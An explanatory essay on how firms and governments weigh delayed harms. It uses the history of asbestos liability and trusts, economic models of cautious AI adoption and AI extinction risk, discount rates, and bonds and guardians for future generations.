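Companies that sold asbestos eventually had to pay for the harm it caused, so their history shows whether the distant prospect of payment made them careful. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. People who inhale its dust may develop scarred lungs (asbestosis) or cancer, often decades later. The table combines American consumption figures from Flanagan's *Asbestos* (2021) with the history of warnings in Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*.

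| Year | US consumption (tonnes) | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 20,400 | A British factory inspector had reported that the dust injured workers' lungs (1898) |
| 1920 | 153,000 | American and Canadian insurers had refused to cover asbestos workers (1918) |
| 1950 | 660,000 | A British study had found asbestosis in a quarter of 363 workers (1930) |
| 1973 | 803,000 | Researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer (1955) and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen (1960) |
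| 2000 | 14,600 | Governments had banned many asbestos products, and courts had made manufacturers pay |

*Too Little Too Late*, a history of Britain's first asbestos rules, argues that there was no compelling medical evidence of the danger until the late 1920s. The 1930 study found asbestosis in 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the job, but American consumption kept growing, with interruptions, until 1973.

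Insurers noticed the slow harm from asbestos early, as defenders of markets would expect, but their refusal to provide cover didn't stop sales. Gee and Greenberg write that insurers later forgot this caution, and that asbestos claims therefore did American insurers enormous damage in the 1990s.

Mesothelioma typically appears about 40 years after a person's first exposure to asbestos. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a company certain to owe $1 million in damages 40 years after a sale would value that cost today at about $142,000. It would value it much lower if it expected that victims would never trace their illness to its product. Investors could not allow for dangers they didn't know about. In the first successful American asbestos lawsuits, lawyers produced evidence that manufacturers had known of the dangers and concealed them, or could have foreseen them.

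A former director of Johns Manville, once the world's largest asbestos company, concluded that research, warnings and dust control "would probably have saved the stockholders" and the industry. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still profitable. So its long-term owners had a selfish reason for caution, but a manager or shareholder who left in 1960 could keep the gains.

Flanagan attributes the fall in sales to bans, which began in 1973, and to the health and liability problems behind them. That same year, an American appeal court upheld damages against a manufacturer of asbestos products for the first time. Because bans and liability arrived together, we can't tell how much each contributed. Customers' fear of the dust may also have reduced sales, but sales continued where the law still allowed asbestos. The world produced about 1.15 million tonnes in 2018, and India was the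 largest consumer in 2017.

Regulators were slow too. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. It decided to ban white asbestos, the most common kind, in 1998, a century after the factory inspector's warning, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

Many victims had to claim from companies that had already failed. GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counted about 100 companies that had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos. Many of them transferred assets to trusts, which took over the duty to pay victims. By the end of 2010 the trusts had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims, an average of roughly $5,300 each. Many victims received more than that in total, because they could claim from several trusts and sue companies that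 were still solvent.

Most asbestos trusts can't pay claims in full because they must keep money for people who fall ill later. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2023) cut its payments from 8% to 7% of a claim's value, and another trust went from 4% to 3.2% in 2024, according to the *ACandS Asbestos Trust Payout Update*. Others pay much more. *Three Asbestos Trusts Bump Up Payment Percentages* (Strand, 2023) reports that one had risen to 58.6%. *The Role of Asbestos Trusts*, a law firm's article, puts the median at 25%.

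Even so, asbestos was an easier case than harm to people not yet born. Most of its victims were alive when the companies sold it, and many lived long enough to sue.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology, such as AI, that might do irreversible harm. Each industry in their model can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If disaster strikes, some industries that have switched can't switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so waiting is worthwhile.

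The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous industries and add the others as confidence grows. In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of proving disastrous. If it did, half of the industries that had adopted it couldn't switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for more caution because a disaster would do more damage, while a short delay would sacrifice little compared with the benefits still to come.

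Firms in the model discount the future at 4%, as society does, but they adopt the new technology too early because they pay for only part of the damage. In the slower-growth example, the formulas imply that society would want an industry that would do damage worth four times its output to wait about 40 years. Its firms would switch after about 29 years if they had to pay for half the damage, and as soon as the new technology was more productive if they paid for none.

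A tax could correct this by charging firms for the expected damage they ignore. For the firms that bear half the damage, it would start at about 71% of what the industry could produce with the new technology and fall to about 12% after 40 years without a disaster. Regulators would need to know how dangerous each industry is, which would be difficult. They could also keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk had fallen. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposes a simpler rule for regulators who don't know how developers learn about risks: a fixed tax on risky research and a firm limit on experiments.

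The case for waiting is weaker if people discover dangers only by using a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast however many industries adopt it, but acknowledge that their answer could change if early use taught people more. Doctors, for example, learned about the dangers of asbestos from the people it had made ill.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed faster growth against the risk of human extinction. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In Jones's first model, society should use AI until

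value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, so some use of AI is worth the risk. The right amount depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the dollar is worth only a quarter as much, society should stop after 4.5 years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, the right-hand side would be 5, and society shouldn't use AI at all. Jones made up the risk figures for illustration, but the answer depends heavily on values that nobody knows well.

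A private developer would count its own profits as the benefit, rather than economic growth for everyone. Because it is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay damages greater than its assets, it would count at most the loss of the company rather than the loss of everyone's lives.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much society should spend on AI safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. The paper's central estimate, which accounts for how far spending could reduce the risk, is that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for a decade. That estimate ignores future people. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises it to 29.5%.

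These results also depend heavily on guesses. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. If Jones is roughly right, though, markets provide too little safety even for people who are alive and have money, because each would rather let the others pay.

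### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI can also harm future people if it denies them cures and longer lives. Jones considered an AI that immediately gave everyone unlimited consumption but carried a one-time risk of extinction. Assuming that extra consumption quickly loses its value, he calculated that society should accept a risk of up to 7%. If the AI also halved the death rate, doubling the average lifespan to 200 years, the limit would rise to 30%. Giving the future more weight lowers the first limit to 3% but raises the second to 91%, because many more people would enjoy the longer lives.

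This calculation seriously challenges the assumption that caring about the future always means caution. However, it compares using AI now with never using it, and waiting a year would sacrifice much less than giving it up forever. In the example, AI would prevent the deaths of 0.5% of the population each year. If only people alive today count, and every death counts equally, a one-year delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Jones agrees that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced, but he also cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth might get humanity through its most dangerous period sooner.

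Governments also discount the future. In 2025 the White House restored guidance from 2003 under which American agencies normally use rates of 3% and 7%. The $1 billion loss a century away counts as $52 million at 3% and $1.2 million at 7%. Agencies may also test lower rates for harm to later generations. Elected officials have another reason to neglect such harm, because they face today's voters every few years.

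### Bonds, reserves and guardians

A government could require a company to set money aside before any harm occurs. If the company put $7.6 million into a reserve that earned 5% a year, the fund would hold $1 billion after a century. This would answer the main objection to Nordhaus's argument, because future people would actually receive the money. But if the fund earned 3%, it would hold only $146 million. Someone would also have to estimate the harm in advance and stop every government in between from spending the money, and no fund could compensate people for extinction.

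A bond works on shorter timescales. The company deposits money, or pays a bonding firm to guarantee it, and loses the money if it doesn't repair the damage it causes. The economist Judson Boomhower found that when Texas made oil and gas producers obtain such guarantees, about 6% of them left the market. Most of those that left were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Pollution also fell among the small firms that stayed.

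Bonds are much weaker if regulators accept a company's promise in place of money. Several American states let large coal companies simply promise to pay for restoring mined land, and some of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Setting a bond for AI would be harder than setting one for an oil well, because the cost of future harm from AI is harder to estimate than the cost of sealing a well.

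Future people could also have a legal representative. When an asbestos trust protects a reorganised company from later claims, American bankruptcy law requires the court to appoint a representative for people who haven't yet claimed. Celotex's trustee consulted such a representative before cutting payments to 7%, and the cut left more money for later victims. The representative has a definite fund to protect, but the court makes the appointment only after the company has gone bankrupt.

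Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations. The bodies must reply publicly but can refuse to comply. Hungary created a more powerful ombudsman in 2008 and reduced the office to a deputy's post within four years. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse in 2006. A guardian for future people may last longer if a court appoints it, as with the asbestos trusts, and if it controls money that legislators can't easily take back.
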